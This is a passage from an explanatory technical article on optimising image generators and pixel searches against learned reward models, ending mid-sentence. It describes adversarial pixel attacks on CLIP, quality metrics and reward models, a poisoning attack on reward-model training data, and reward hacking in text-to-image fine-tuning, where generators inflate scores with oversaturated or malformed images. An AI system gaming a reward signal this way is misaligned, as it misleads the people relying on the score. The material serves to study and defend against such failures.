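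Zhu and colleagues then consider a program that picks the option with the highest estimated score. They measure its regret, the true score of the best option minus the true score of the chosen one, averaged over prompts. They prove that for at least one problem with only four options, the program's expected regret is at least 0.1 for every n greater than 1.

More comparisons do not always help. Suppose an unusual image is 1 point worse than the best one, and people compare the two only once. All other comparisons are between familiar images. The unusual image has a 27% chance of winning its comparison. If it wins, its best-fitting score is the highest the model allows, and the program picks it. A million more comparisons of the familiar images would not change that 27% chance of picking the worse image.

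### A small average error and a bad choice

A reward model can pass every ordinary test and still lead a program to choose a terrible image. Suppose the true scores of three images are A = 2, B = 1 and C = −10, and the model scores them 2, 1 and 3. A and B are common in the training distribution, while C makes up 1 in 100,000 images. The model's average error is 13/100,000 = 0.00013 points, and it misranks fewer than 1 in 10,000 random pairs. But a program that chooses whichever of the three images the model scores highest will choose C, with a regret of 12 points.

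If C were ten times rarer, the average error would be ten times smaller and the regret would still be 12. A low average error therefore doesn't guarantee low regret without a second condition that limits which images the program can choose or how strongly it can favour them.

One sufficient condition is that every available image is common enough. Let ε be the average error and p the lowest frequency of any available image. If the program picks C over A, the model must have scored C at least as high as A, so the errors on the two images must add up to at least the regret. Weighted by frequency, those errors add up to no more than ε. It follows that

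regret ≤ ε/p

In the example, this gives 0.00013/0.00001 = 13, just above the actual 12. The bound is useless for pixel space because nearly all images there have a frequency of zero.

Another sufficient condition limits the selection instead of the images. If a program makes no image more than K times as common as it is in the training distribution, the reward model's average error on the images produced is at most K × ε. The program's regret, compared with the best program under the same limit, is at most 2Kε. Drawing four candidates from the training distribution and keeping the highest-scoring one makes no image more than four times as common. Image C would turn up among the four about once in 25,000 tries, for an average loss of 0.0005 points per try. With the same reward model and 100,000 candidates, C would turn up 63% of the time and the program would pick it whenever it did, for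 an average loss of about 7.6 points. A search that alters pixel values directly has no such limit, while a penalty for moving away from the base model discourages large departures.

### Pessimistic choice

A program can also account for uncertainty in the weights. Zhu and colleagues propose a pessimistic method, which considers all the weights that are plausible given the data, finds each option's lowest score under any of them, and picks the option whose lowest score is highest. If the data put A's score at 2 ± 0.1 and C's at 3 ± 14, the lowest scores are 1.9 and −11, so the program picks A.

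This method has a guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ,

regret ≤ C × √((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²) × ‖(Σ + λI)^(−1/2) (φ* − v)‖

Here Σ is the average of (φ(A) − φ(B))(φ(A) − φ(B))ᵀ over the comparisons, φ* is the average feature list of the best options, and v is a reference list that the user chooses. B is a limit on the size of the weights, γ depends on how large the scores can get, and λ is a small positive number that keeps the formula defined when no compared pair differs along some direction. The last factor, the coverage term, is small if φ* differs from v only in ways that the compared images also differed, and large otherwise.

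For HappyFaces, with the unsmiling SAD face as the reference and λ set at 0.01, the coverage term is 1.0 if the best image is a smiling face marked HAPPY and 7.1 if it is a smiling face marked SAD. As the comparisons accumulate, the user can reduce λ in proportion to 1/n, and the square root in the formula shrinks as 1/√n. But the coverage term for the smiling SAD face then grows as √n, so the bound stops improving. Someone whose true weights are (5, −2) would like the smiling SAD face best, at 5 points, but the pessimistic program would keep giving her the smiling HAPPY face, at 3.

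The pessimistic choice requires less coverage from the data than the ordinary choice does. The data must cover the best option, but the bad ones can be as poorly covered as C was. If the data don't cover the best option, the program is still guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best option they cover well. Zhu and colleagues also prove that in the worst case no method can improve on this guarantee by more than a constant factor.

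The theorem is more useful for showing what the regret depends on than for calculating it. If scores can reach 5 points, 1/γ is about 150. With 100 features and a million comparisons, the square root is then about 1.5 points, before multiplying by C and the coverage term. The theorem also assumes fixed features, whereas engineers usually retrain much of the network. Zhu and colleagues say their algorithm may not be directly usable with neural networks, and point to approximations. The plausible range of a score reflects only the features on the list. If an embedding has lost the positions of objects, or if a buyer cares who painted a picture, the program can give a narrow range around a wrong score.

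Zhu and colleagues note that a program could improve the coverage by asking people to compare the pairs whose feature differences the earlier comparisons cover worst. In HappyFaces, that pair is a smiling face marked SAD and an unsmiling face marked HAPPY, and Armstrong's candidate rules also disagree about it. Even if only 1% of the comparisons used such pairs, the coverage term for the smiling SAD face would level off at about 5, and the guarantee would again improve with every new batch of data.

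## Searching pixel space for the highest score

A program that edits pixels directly can produce any image, but it cannot try them all. It therefore uses the gradient of the score, which gives how fast the score would rise if each colour value of each pixel rose. The program calculates this by working backwards through the network, as engineers do when they train a reward model, but it changes the image and keeps the network's weights fixed.

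### Gradient ascent on an image

The program starts from random noise or a photograph, computes the gradient, moves every value slightly in the direction that raises the score, and repeats. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 255, one step is

x ← clip(x + s × ∇r(x))

where ∇r(x) is the gradient, s is the step size, and "clip" brings back any value that has left the valid range. A common variant moves every value by the same amount ε, up or down depending on the sign of its gradient:

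x ← clip(x + ε × sign(∇r(x)))

A simple score shows why such a search tends to find noise. Suppose the score of a 512 × 512 image is a weighted sum of its 786,432 values, every weight is either 0.001 or −0.001, and the signs are scattered at random. The program raises each value with a positive weight by 1/255, which is one level in the usual format, and lowers the others by the same amount. The score rises by

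786,432 × 0.001 × 1/255 ≈ 3.1

Nobody would see the difference, but the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that people will choose the altered copy over the original 96% of the time. If each value instead moves up or down at random, most of the effects cancel out, and the score typically changes by √786,432 × 0.001/255 ≈ 0.003. An engineer who tested the score by adding random noise would therefore conclude that it was very stable.

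Large, visible changes can also have little effect on the score. Brightening the whole picture by ten levels typically changes the score by about 0.03, because the positive and negative weights nearly cancel. To reach the maximum, the program sets every value with a positive weight to 1 and every other value to 0. The result is coloured static, which scores 393 points more than a plain grey image.

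A real network behaves much like a weighted sum when the changes to the image are small enough. *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on No Reference Image Quality Models* (2024) reports a strong link between how far an attack can move a quality score and the sum of the absolute values in the score's gradient. In the example above, that sum is 786. The paper's defence is to train the network to keep the sum small.

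### Early evidence

In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier give the wrong answer. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) attributes these to people and networks using slightly different rules. The two rules agree on the training images, new test images and even images with random noise, but an attacker can search for images on which they disagree. The same altered image often fools several networks without fooling people, so agreement between networks is weak evidence that people would agree with them.

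Two years later, Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune published images that people could not recognise but that classifiers labelled with high confidence. They used genetic algorithms, which make random variations of images and keep the ones that score highest. Their result shows that any search good enough at raising the score can run into this problem, even if it doesn't follow a gradient.

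Researchers had the same trouble with feature visualisation, in which a program searches for an image that strongly activates some part of a network, to show what that part responds to. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (Wybitul, Rando and colleagues, 2026) traces the technique to DeepDream, a Google project from 2015. To get readable pictures, researchers needed an image prior, a constraint that keeps the search among natural-looking images. Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert (2017) described several, such as penalising fine-grained patterns, or shifting and rotating the image between steps.

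### One image for ten paintings

The same kind of search works on CLIP, the network behind many reward models. Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, looked for a single image that would match the titles of ten famous paintings, including the *Mona Lisa* and *The Starry Night*. At each step, their program found the title that the image matched worst and changed the image to improve that match. They tried three versions of the search:

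| Image | CLIP similarity to the titles |
|---|---|
| Real painting, with its own title | 0.27 to 0.33 |
| Random noise | 0.12 to 0.18 |
| Gradient ascent from random noise | 0.54 to 0.55 |
| Gradient ascent from an existing image, with a limit on each pixel's change | 0.45 to 0.49 |
| Trial and error with an image decoder | 0.32 to 0.38 |

The search started from random noise and, after 1,000 steps, produced one unrecognisable image that CLIP scored far higher against all ten titles than it scored any of the paintings against its own title. Ordinary noise scored poorly, so the high scores came from the particular pattern the search found rather than from graininess in general.

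Freiberger and colleagues link this result to a gap in CLIP's embeddings. CLIP places images and texts in separate regions, so even a good caption usually has a similarity of only about 0.3 with its picture, where 1 would be a perfect match. They suspected that an unnatural image might land closer to the texts than any natural image can. They found that narrowing the gap made their images less effective, which is consistent with this explanation.

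The changes were visible in this case. When the program started from an existing image, it failed if the limit on each pixel's change was too small. Other researchers have fooled CLIP about one label with small changes, but matching ten titles at once is harder.

PickScore is a fine-tuned CLIP, so similar images probably exist for it, although the fine-tuning could have made them harder or easier to find.

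### Attacks on quality metrics and reward models

There is more evidence on image-quality metrics, networks that rate how good a picture looks. *Comparing the Robustness of Modern No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics* (Antsiferova, Abud and colleagues, 2023) tested nine kinds of attack on 15 metrics that need no original for comparison. The metrics were rescaled so that scores before an attack lay between 0 and 1. The average rise in score after an attack ranged from 0.10 for MANIQA to 2.59 for FPR, which is more than twice the entire range of normal scores. NIMA, which learned from the AVA photograph ratings, was among the most robust, with an average rise of 0.17.

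These averages include weak attacks. Attacks that took many small steps worked better than those that took one large step against all 15 metrics. For the metric HyperIQA, a single large step lowered the scores overall while repeated small steps raised them, probably because a gradient is only accurate close to the current image. The more robust metrics tended to crop or resize the image first, which may break up patterns that depend on exact pixel positions.

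Such failures also occur without a deliberate attack. Antsiferova and colleagues cite work in which images became brighter when a program optimised LPIPS, the network-based distance described earlier. They also note that some video encoders have a setting that raises VMAF, a learned quality score, but may make the video look worse.

Nobody appears to have published a direct pixel search against PickScore, ImageReward or HPSv2, so it isn't known how much one would raise their scores. Several related results suggest that these models are vulnerable. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) describes an attack on reward models during training, tested on ImageReward and a reward model built from CLIP. The attack changes an image's pixels by at most 8/255 so that its features inside the reward model resemble those of a different image, and puts such images into 2% of the training data. This shows that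 small pixel changes can distort the features inside reward models, but the attack was meant to corrupt training rather than raise a finished model's score.

Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, come closer to a direct measurement. They estimated how far HPSv2's score for an image falls after the most damaging small change to its pixels:

sharpness = r(x) − r(x − ρ × ∇r(x)/‖∇r(x)‖)

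where ρ is the size of the change. They tracked this quantity while changing a generator's weights to raise the HPSv2 score. The more sensitive HPSv2 was to small changes in the generated images, the lower PickScore and ImageReward rated those images, with correlations of −0.80 and −0.67. This is suggestive, but both quantities could have drifted simply because training went on, and the judges were other reward models rather than people.

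Some developers now try to make their reward models less sensitive to such changes. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a reward model trained on about 5 million pairs of images that people had voted on. During training, the developers randomly varied each image's brightness, contrast and saturation, and added random noise to its pixels. This should help against accidental differences between images, but random noise affects the score far less than a change chosen to raise it. In the linear example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 moves the score by only about 0.09 points, while changing each pixel by one level in the right direction adds 3.1. Training on such noise would therefore do little to change the network's weights.

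### Direct Ascent Synthesis

Following the gradient of a learned score can produce recognisable pictures, although the results so far suggest that it leads to noise. In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) ran gradient ascent on ordinary CLIP networks, without a generator, and got recognisable pictures of an erupting volcano in Iceland and of Cambridge on a winter night.

Their program builds the image from a stack of grids. The coarsest is a single colour for the whole picture, the next has 2 × 2 cells, and the finest has 224 × 224, one for each pixel. The program enlarges every grid to full size and adds them up:

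I = 1/2 + 1/2 × tanh(resize(P₁) + resize(P₂) + … + resize(P₂₂₄))

Here P₁ to P₂₂₄ are the grids. The tanh function maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, so the finished values lie between 0 and 1. The program adjusts all the grids together to bring the image's embedding closer to the prompt's.

The grids change how quickly different patterns grow, but they exclude almost no images, because the finest grid could produce practically any image by itself, including the noise that a plain search finds. Each cell of the 28 × 28 grid controls a block of 8 × 8 pixels. If brightening the whole block would raise the score, the gradients of its 64 pixels add up, and one step changes the block about 64 times as much as it would with the finest grid alone. The gradients cancel if a checkerboard inside the block would raise the score instead, so only finer grids add to that pattern.

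In a short search, broad shapes therefore develop much further than fine patterns. Similarly, in the HappyFaces example, the feature that registered more strongly received most of the weight. Fort and Whitaker ran only 100 steps, and they report that the contrast in their images is spread across coarse and fine detail in about the same proportions as in natural photographs.

They also altered the image before computing each gradient. At every step, the program made 32 copies, shifted each one by up to 56 pixels horizontally and vertically, and added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. Shifting an image leaves a recognizable object such as a volcano intact, but in the linear example it removes most of the gain from small changes to pixel values. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible shifts, and averaging over all of them replaces each weight with the average of 12,769 weights of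 random sign. Moving every value by one level in the best direction then adds only about 0.02 points instead of 3.1.

Random noise helps in a real network by averaging out responses that depend on exact pixel values. It would have no effect on the gradient of a linear score, which is the same everywhere. Fort and Whitaker found that both shifts and noise were crucial in combination with the grids.

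The program also averaged the gradients from three CLIP networks, since a pattern that exploits one may not work on the others. This mattered less, improving the pictures only marginally. A single network was enough, although some CLIP networks worked badly for no obvious reason.

Fort and Whitaker compare three images to show what each part contributes. The plain pixel search gives a pattern that looks like noise. Adding shifts, noise and several networks produces some structure, but a coherent picture appears only once the grids are included. They judged the difference by eye and didn't measure it.

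They also had to correct their prompts, because CLIP gives high scores to images that contain the right words, so the search could spell out the subject instead of drawing it. An image prior that favours broad shapes doesn't remove legible writing, because the writing isn't noise. To discourage it, they gave the phrase "Optical Character Recognition" a negative weight, which lowered an image's score the more it resembled that phrase. They also gave "multiple exposure" a negative weight to stop images from overlapping.

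Wybitul and colleagues used the method to study Gemma 3 4B, a Google model that takes both text and images. For a word such as "Jupiter", they recorded the network's internal numbers at one layer, then searched for an image that produced similar numbers there. Each image was 448 × 448 pixels and combined grids from 8 × 8 upwards, and each search took 600 steps. They then asked GPT-5, which played no part in the search, to name what the image showed.

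When GPT-5 was told the category, it recognised more than half of the animals in images made from Gemma's first layer, and about 70% of the seasons, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four. It almost never recognised famous people or nationalities, and without the category, it reliably recognised only animals. Wybitul and colleagues warn that people would not easily recognise many of the images that GPT-5 did. Some images contained written words instead of a picture of the subject, as had happened with CLIP.

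### Classifiers trained against small changes

Another way to get recognisable pictures is to change the network rather than the search. In adversarial training, the program first looks for the small change to each training image that raises the loss most, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the changed image. Training looks for the weights θ that minimise the average of

max loss(θ; x + δ), over all changes δ no larger than ρ

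The linear score shows how this affects the weights. Suppose the model scores the image people chose 3 points above the other one. The ordinary loss is only 0.05, which leaves training little to correct. But changing each pixel of the chosen image by one level can lower its score by 3.1 points, which reverses the ranking and raises the loss to 0.74. To reduce that loss, training has to shrink the many small weights that allow such a drop in score. It can keep weights that add up across a broad shape and produce a large gap between the two images' scores.

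In 2019, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues used a single adversarially trained classifier to generate recognisable images by gradient ascent on pixels, without a stack of grids. The classifier had learned only to label pictures. Kim and Sim cite evidence that adversarially trained classifiers also steer diffusion models towards better images than classifiers trained without it. But they consider adversarial training impractical for reward models because it needs larger networks and more labelled data.

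Fort and Lakshminarayanan propose the interpretability-robustness hypothesis, which is that a network should be hard to fool if attacks on it usually produce changes that make sense to people. They trained classifiers on several resolutions of each image at once, combined the predictions of different layers, and found that attacks on the resulting classifiers often produced images of the target object. Other researchers later attacked this defence, and Fort disputed how they had implemented their attacks, so its exact strength is unsettled.

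### What comes from the score and what from the prior

The subject of a Direct Ascent Synthesis picture comes from the learned score. The grids, shifts and noise are the same for every prompt, so they cannot specify a volcano. Wybitul and colleagues' results support this. Their method stayed much the same while the score changed, and animals were often recognisable in images made from Gemma's early layers but almost never in those made from layers 15 and 20. In that part of the network, the words "apple" and "orange" matched white noise better than photographs of the fruit, and the image prior could not make up for such a poor score.

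The pictures look natural much more because of the prior than because of the network. With an ordinary CLIP network, the plain search gives noise, and the grids make the picture coherent. But adversarial training can make a network produce recognisable pictures with much less help from the prior. Fort and Whitaker say there is still no complete theory of why the grids work so well.

None of this shows that the natural-looking image has the highest score, because the grids can also represent noise-like images and the search reaches other images first. Fort and Whitaker say that both natural images and noise-like patterns can match a given embedding, but they give no scores comparing the two. Freiberger and colleagues' results suggest that the maximum for plain CLIP isn't natural, since their unrecognisable image scored 0.54 and the real paintings scored about 0.3. They used a different CLIP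 network, though, so this may not hold for Fort and Whitaker's. The difference between the image a search finds and the highest-scoring image also matters in the argument over what a network's most face-like image would look like.

A natural-looking image could still maximise the score averaged over shifts, noise and several networks. Many noise patterns would score badly on that average because they depend on exact pixel positions. One could test this by running a long search on the averaged score, without the grids and from many starting points, and comparing the best results with the recognisable pictures. If noise-like images still scored higher, the pictures would look natural because of the order in which the search finds images.

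People may not like a picture even if it is recognisable. Fort and Whitaker searched only for a better match with a caption, and they did not have people compare their pictures with those of an ordinary generator. The same search on a preference reward model might produce a recognisable harbour with exaggerated colours, and no test for noise would catch the exaggeration.

A stricter prior would confine the search to images that a generator can make. In their trial-and-error search, Freiberger and colleagues used only Stable Diffusion's decoder, which turns the model's internal numbers into pixels. After about 560,000 candidates, they had an image that matched all ten titles at least as well as the real paintings did. The decoder can produce unnatural images because the search chooses the decoder's inputs directly and skips the diffusion process. *ReNO* (2024) keeps the whole generator and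 adjusts only the starting noise, using HPSv2, PickScore, ImageReward and CLIP together as the score. It still deliberately avoids the true maximum, because images found there are expected to exploit the reward models.

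## Training an image generator against a learned score

A generator is trained on real pictures, so it rarely makes the coloured static that searching directly over pixels can produce. How long this remains true depends on how engineers use the score. They can leave the generator's weights alone and pick its highest-scoring images, or change the weights so that it makes high-scoring images.

### Choosing the best of n

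Best-of-n selection generates n images for a prompt, scores them and keeps the one with the highest score. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far this moves the output from the base model. To calculate it, we divide each selected image's frequency after selection by its frequency in the base model, take the logarithm, and average over the selected images. The result is in nats if the logarithm is natural.

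Let u be the share of the base model's images for this prompt that score lower than a given image. All n candidates fall below that level with probability uⁿ, so selection makes images at that level n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as common. The average of ln u over the winners is −1/n. If no two images have the same score, this gives

KL = ln n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The divergence is 0.6 nats for n = 4, 3.2 for n = 64 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. With n = 64, a typical selected image is about 24 times as common as it was in the base model, and none is more than 64 times as common. Going from 64 candidates to 1,000 takes 16 times as much computing and adds only 2.7 nats, so best-of-n selection seldom moves the output far from the base model.

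### Optimising the starting noise

A program can improve a single starting noise instead of drawing many and keeping the one that gives the highest-scoring image. *ReNO* follows the gradient of the score with respect to the noise for 50 steps and keeps the highest-scoring image it finds. It uses generators that turn noise into a picture in one step, because a gradient passed back through dozens of generation steps can grow or shrink out of control. Each image takes 20 to 50 seconds.

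The weights stay fixed, but the search could still reach noise of a kind that the generator never met in training. Random noise made of d numbers nearly always has a length close to √d, so ReNO adds a term to the score that is highest at about that length:

K(ε) = (d − 1) × ln‖ε‖ − ‖ε‖²/2

For noise made up of 16,384 numbers, the best length is about 128. But K constrains only the length, so it doesn't rule out noise in which every number is exactly 1. That noise also has a length of 128, although no random draw would produce it. The small number of steps is therefore a second safeguard.

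ReNO demonstrated these limits with a score that added up one colour channel, such as blue, over the whole image and subtracted the other two. A solid blue image would score highest. The search first recoloured the car in the picture and then began recolouring the background, but it didn't end in solid blue.

People preferred images from the generator SD-Turbo with ReNO to those without it in 77% of comparisons when the score combined four reward models. The average similarity between images for the same prompt also fell from 0.77 to 0.71. When the search used only CLIP's score, objects more often had the colours the prompt asked for, but the average rating from LAION's aesthetic predictor dropped from 5.65 to 5.48.

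### Reinforcement learning on samples

Selection and noise optimisation repeat their work for every picture. Fine-tuning changes the generator once, after which each picture costs no more than before.

DDPO, which Kevin Black and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this by reinforcement learning. It treats each denoising step as a choice. The program draws the result of a step from a normal distribution around the network's estimate, so it can calculate how probable that result was. Once the finished image has a score, training makes the steps behind high-scoring images more probable and those behind low-scoring images less probable:

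change in weights = step size × advantage × gradient of ln p(step)

The advantage is how far the image's score lies above or below the average. Suppose the network's estimate for one value is 0, with a standard deviation of 1, and two samples are +1 and −1. Their finished images score 5 and 3, so the advantages are +1 and −1. For this distribution, the gradient of ln p with respect to the estimate is the sample minus the estimate. The first sample contributes 1 × 1 and the second (−1) × (−1), so both raise the estimate.

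This method needs only the scores, not their gradients, so it also works when the score comes from a program that can't be differentiated. However, it needs many samples. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) compared methods on 45 prompts that each named a common animal, using the LAION predictor's rating as the score. DDPO reached an average of 7.4 after scoring 50,000 images. The paper's own gradient-based method raised the score more than 200 times faster.

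Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO extended reinforcement learning in 2025 to flow-matching generators. These learn which direction leads from noise towards a picture and normally follow it without any further randomness. Reinforcement learning needs several different attempts to compare, so both methods add noise at each step, using an equivalent random process. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, set out the calculation that follows. The program generates a group of images for one prompt, and the advantage of image i is

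advantage = (score of i − group's mean score)/(standard deviation of the group's scores)

Training against a learned score usually includes a penalty on the KL divergence from the base model. Dividing each prompt's scores by a measure of their scale keeps the updates at a similar size across prompts.

### Passing the gradient into the weights

The generator is also a neural network, so backpropagation can carry the score's gradient through the pixels to the generator's weights. Training then changes the pixels only by changing those weights, and the same weights have to work for every prompt and starting noise.

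Xu and colleagues used this approach in their method ReFL to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.4 on ImageReward's score. Their generator took 40 denoising steps, and at each step they scored its prediction of the finished picture. The scores were all low up to step 15, but after step 30 they mostly separated good pictures from bad ones. ReFL therefore stops at a random point in the last ten steps, predicts the finished picture, and passes the gradient of the prediction's score back through that one step. It also continues ordinary training on captioned pictures to slow overfitting.

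Clark and colleagues' DRaFT completes the picture before scoring it, then passes the gradient back through the last K steps. Gradients exploded when they passed through all 50 steps. With HPSv2 as the training score, Stable Diffusion 1.4 started at an average of 0.270. It reached 0.303 with all 50 steps and 0.347 with only the last one. A variant that adds fresh noise to the finished picture and repeats the last step, to get a steadier gradient, reached 0.354.

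Xu and colleagues found that using only the last step made training very unstable and gave bad results, whereas Clark and colleagues found that it slightly outperformed ReFL. They trained only a small set of weights added to the model, which may have helped.

### Selection and fine-tuning on one score

Xu and colleagues also compared fine-tuning with selection. For each method, people compared its images with ordinary images from Stable Diffusion 1.4:

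| Method | Mean ImageReward score | Win rate against the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.11 | |
| Best of 64, chosen by ImageReward | 1.34 | 73.3% |
| ReFL, trained on ImageReward | 0.61 | 58.4% |
| Best of 64, chosen by an early version of HPSv2 | 0.63 | 67.2% |
| Best of 64, chosen by PickScore | 0.70 | 72.2% |

Most of the difference in win rates between fine-tuning and selection reflects how far each method raised the score, so it is not good evidence that fine-tuning spoils images and selection doesn't. Fine-tuning with ReFL raised the score by 0.50 points, and selection raised it by 1.23. If we read ImageReward's scores as Bradley–Terry scores, those gains predict win rates of 62% and 77%, and both methods fell about four percentage points short. On a second set of 90 difficult prompts, ReFL raised the score by only 0.30 points and won 58.7% of comparisons, slightly more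 than the 57% predicted. Comparing the methods at the same mean score, or at the same KL divergence, would better test whether one does more damage than the other.

Selection by the early HPS gave almost the same mean ImageReward score as ReFL, but won 67% of comparisons, compared with 58% for ReFL. ImageReward wasn't used in that selection, so its score rose only because the images were better by another standard. A higher score is weaker evidence of better images when a system has been optimized to raise that score.

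The comparison also doesn't account for how many pictures each method generates. Best-of-64 selection makes 64 for each one it delivers, while the fine-tuned generator makes one. For someone who can generate only one picture, the relevant figure is the 58% win rate, which is a real improvement.

### The overoptimisation curve

When engineers keep training, the score typically goes on rising while human judgement improves, peaks and then falls. A simple case shows how this happens. Let s be how much more saturated the colours are than in the base model's pictures, and suppose people's true preference is 2s − s². They like richer colour up to s = 1 and less of it beyond that. The reward model learned from pictures with s between 0 and 0.8, where more colour was always better, and it scores every picture at s:

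| Added saturation | Learned score | True preference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | −3 |

The learned score ranks every pair in its training distribution correctly. At s = 2, people like the pictures no better than the base model's, and at s = 3 they like them much less. The learned score doesn't show where this turning point is.

Xu and colleagues used human judges to measure part of such a fall in RAFT, a method that generates ten images for each of 10,000 prompts, fine-tunes the generator on the highest-scoring image for each prompt, and repeats the process. People preferred its images to the base model's in 49.9% of comparisons after one round, 30.9% after two and 21.0% after three. Xu and colleagues attributed the decline to overfitting. If every round had copied the winners perfectly, three rounds would have been equivalent to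 choosing the best of 1,000 images. Part of the decline may therefore come from imperfect copying, since the generator was learning from its own output each time.

Clark and colleagues' results show that fine-tuning quickly pushes a generator's scores above the range that ordinary generators reach. They list HPSv2 averages for eight generators without DRaFT or ReFL, from GLIDE at 0.236 to Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 at 0.279. Fine-tuning on HPSv2 took Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 0.270 to 0.354, a gain almost twice as large as the spread between those eight. Fine-tuning the same generator on PickScore instead raised its HPSv2 average only to 0.287, so most of the larger gain appeared only when HPSv2 was itself the target.

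### Colour, variety and extra arms

Late in training, a generator's pictures develop faults but usually remain recognisable, unlike the noise-like images that pixel searches find. Clark and colleagues found that training on HPSv2 made pictures more colourful and less like photographs. A generator trained on a mixture of scores sometimes filled its pictures with detail even when the prompt asked for a simple drawing. The changes also appeared well beyond the training prompts. A generator trained on only 45 animals used the same style for other subjects.

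Other scores often fail to detect the change in colour. Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev, a strong open generator, on HPSv2 with Flow-GRPO, and its images tended to become oversaturated. PickScore, ImageReward and the LAION predictor all scored these images higher on average than the original generator's. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which checked whether the images contained what the prompts described, gave the trained generator 58.8 out of 100 and the original 61.3. The preference models probably all learned to score rich colour highly from similar judgements, so their agreement is weak evidence that people would like the result.

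The loss of variety comes more simply from maximising the average score. If a generator can make two quite different pictures of a fox, scoring 7.9 and 8.0, making only the second gives a higher average than making both equally often, so training removes the first. In Clark and colleagues' animal experiments, the images improved at first but eventually collapsed to very similar, high-scoring ones. Randomly disabling as many as 95% of the units in the aesthetic predictor didn't prevent this. A bonus for differences between images restored some variety, but the pictures became overly stylised and their aesthetic scores fell.

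Malformed objects can appear even when the score contains no error. In one experiment, Clark and colleagues rewarded images that are hard to compress. A program compressed each image with JPEG, the common format for photographs, restored it, and measured how much the restored copy differed from the original. This calculation is exact and involves no learned judgement. When training went too far, it covered the images with fine texture and removed much of their content. One octopus ended up with more than eight arms, a defect the score had no term for.

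Moderate training also had benefits. After fine-tuning, Stable Diffusion almost always drew "a raccoon washing dishes" correctly, up from less than half the time. It is difficult to keep such gains while avoiding the faults.

### Janus-Pro under four scores

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, examined these faults more systematically. They trained Janus-Pro, an open model that builds an image piece by piece instead of removing noise, with reinforcement learning under four settings:

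- HPSv2, for human preference.
- Grounding DINO, an object detector, to check that the requested objects are present.
- ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt.
- HPSv2 and Grounding DINO together.

Training ran for about 3,000 steps, and the researchers tracked these scores and several others throughout. Targeting HPSv2 raised HPSv2 and the LAION aesthetic score but lowered the scores for correct objects and agreement with the prompt. The plots for this run stop at 1,200 steps because the measurements began to collapse soon afterwards. Targeting either of the two prompt-matching scores raised that score but lowered the measures of preference, aesthetics and image quality. Combining HPSv2 with the detector gave steadier and more moderate gains. PickScore and two other scores that no run used as a target did not rise consistently under any setting.

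The images matched these measurements. Training on HPSv2 produced vivid backgrounds and unrealistic colours, and adding the detector did not remove them. Training on the prompt-matching scores produced plain scenes with the requested object in the middle. All four settings also produced malformed objects, including bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. A larger version of Janus-Pro, with seven billion parameters instead of one billion, showed similar trends.

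Yinan Zhang and colleagues, whom Hong and colleagues cite, hypothesize that direct access to the score's gradient makes a training method more prone to reward hacking. Gradient access may increase the risk, but in these runs reinforcement learning without it led to the same sorts of fault.

A drop in one automatic score doesn't prove that people like the pictures less, since that score has faults of its own. To test the scores directly, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair had the same prompt, but human judges had identified one as free of visible damage and the other as malformed. Each score should be higher for the undamaged image:

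| Score | Undamaged higher | Equal | Damaged higher | Accuracy, counting ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |

Random guessing on 202 pairs would score between 43% and 57% about 95% of the time, so HPSv2's 53% is indistinguishable from guessing. The aesthetic predictor and MANIQA did worse than guessing, so they may respond to something that accompanies the damage. In the tests described earlier, gradient attacks on pixels changed MANIQA's scores the least, so resistance to tiny pixel changes evidently doesn't ensure that a metric detects defects such as a third leg.

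The detector, ORM and UnifiedReward failed differently, often giving both images the same score. When their scores differed, the undamaged image scored higher in 74% to 78% of cases. An object detector is unlikely to give a lower score to an image of a bear-headed man, because the image still contains a man and a bear.

ImageReward did best of the existing scores, perhaps because Xu and colleagues told its annotators to rank a correctly formed image, in most cases, above one that fits the prompt better. Their guidelines included the example that Spider-Man should have only two legs. The annotators found distorted or missing body parts in about 21% of the images.

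### An added artifact detector

Hong and colleagues' remedy was to add a score for malformed objects. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model, an image and asked whether it contained unrealistic artifacts. The score is the probability of the answer "no", as a share of the probabilities of "yes" and "no":

artifact score = p(no)/(p(yes) + p(no))

A program improved the wording of the model's instruction without retraining the model. In each round, it collected images that the model had judged wrongly, had a language model analyze the mistakes and rewrite the instruction, tested the new versions, and kept the best for the next round. One resulting instruction was to look for irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

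This detector gave the undamaged image the higher score in 161 of the 202 pairs, an accuracy of 80%. Hong and colleagues had tuned the instruction on about 200 labelled images of the same kind, so accuracy on new images may be lower.

They then repeated the training runs with the detector's score added. On a benchmark called WISE, OpenAI's GPT-4o marked the resulting images for realism and looks:

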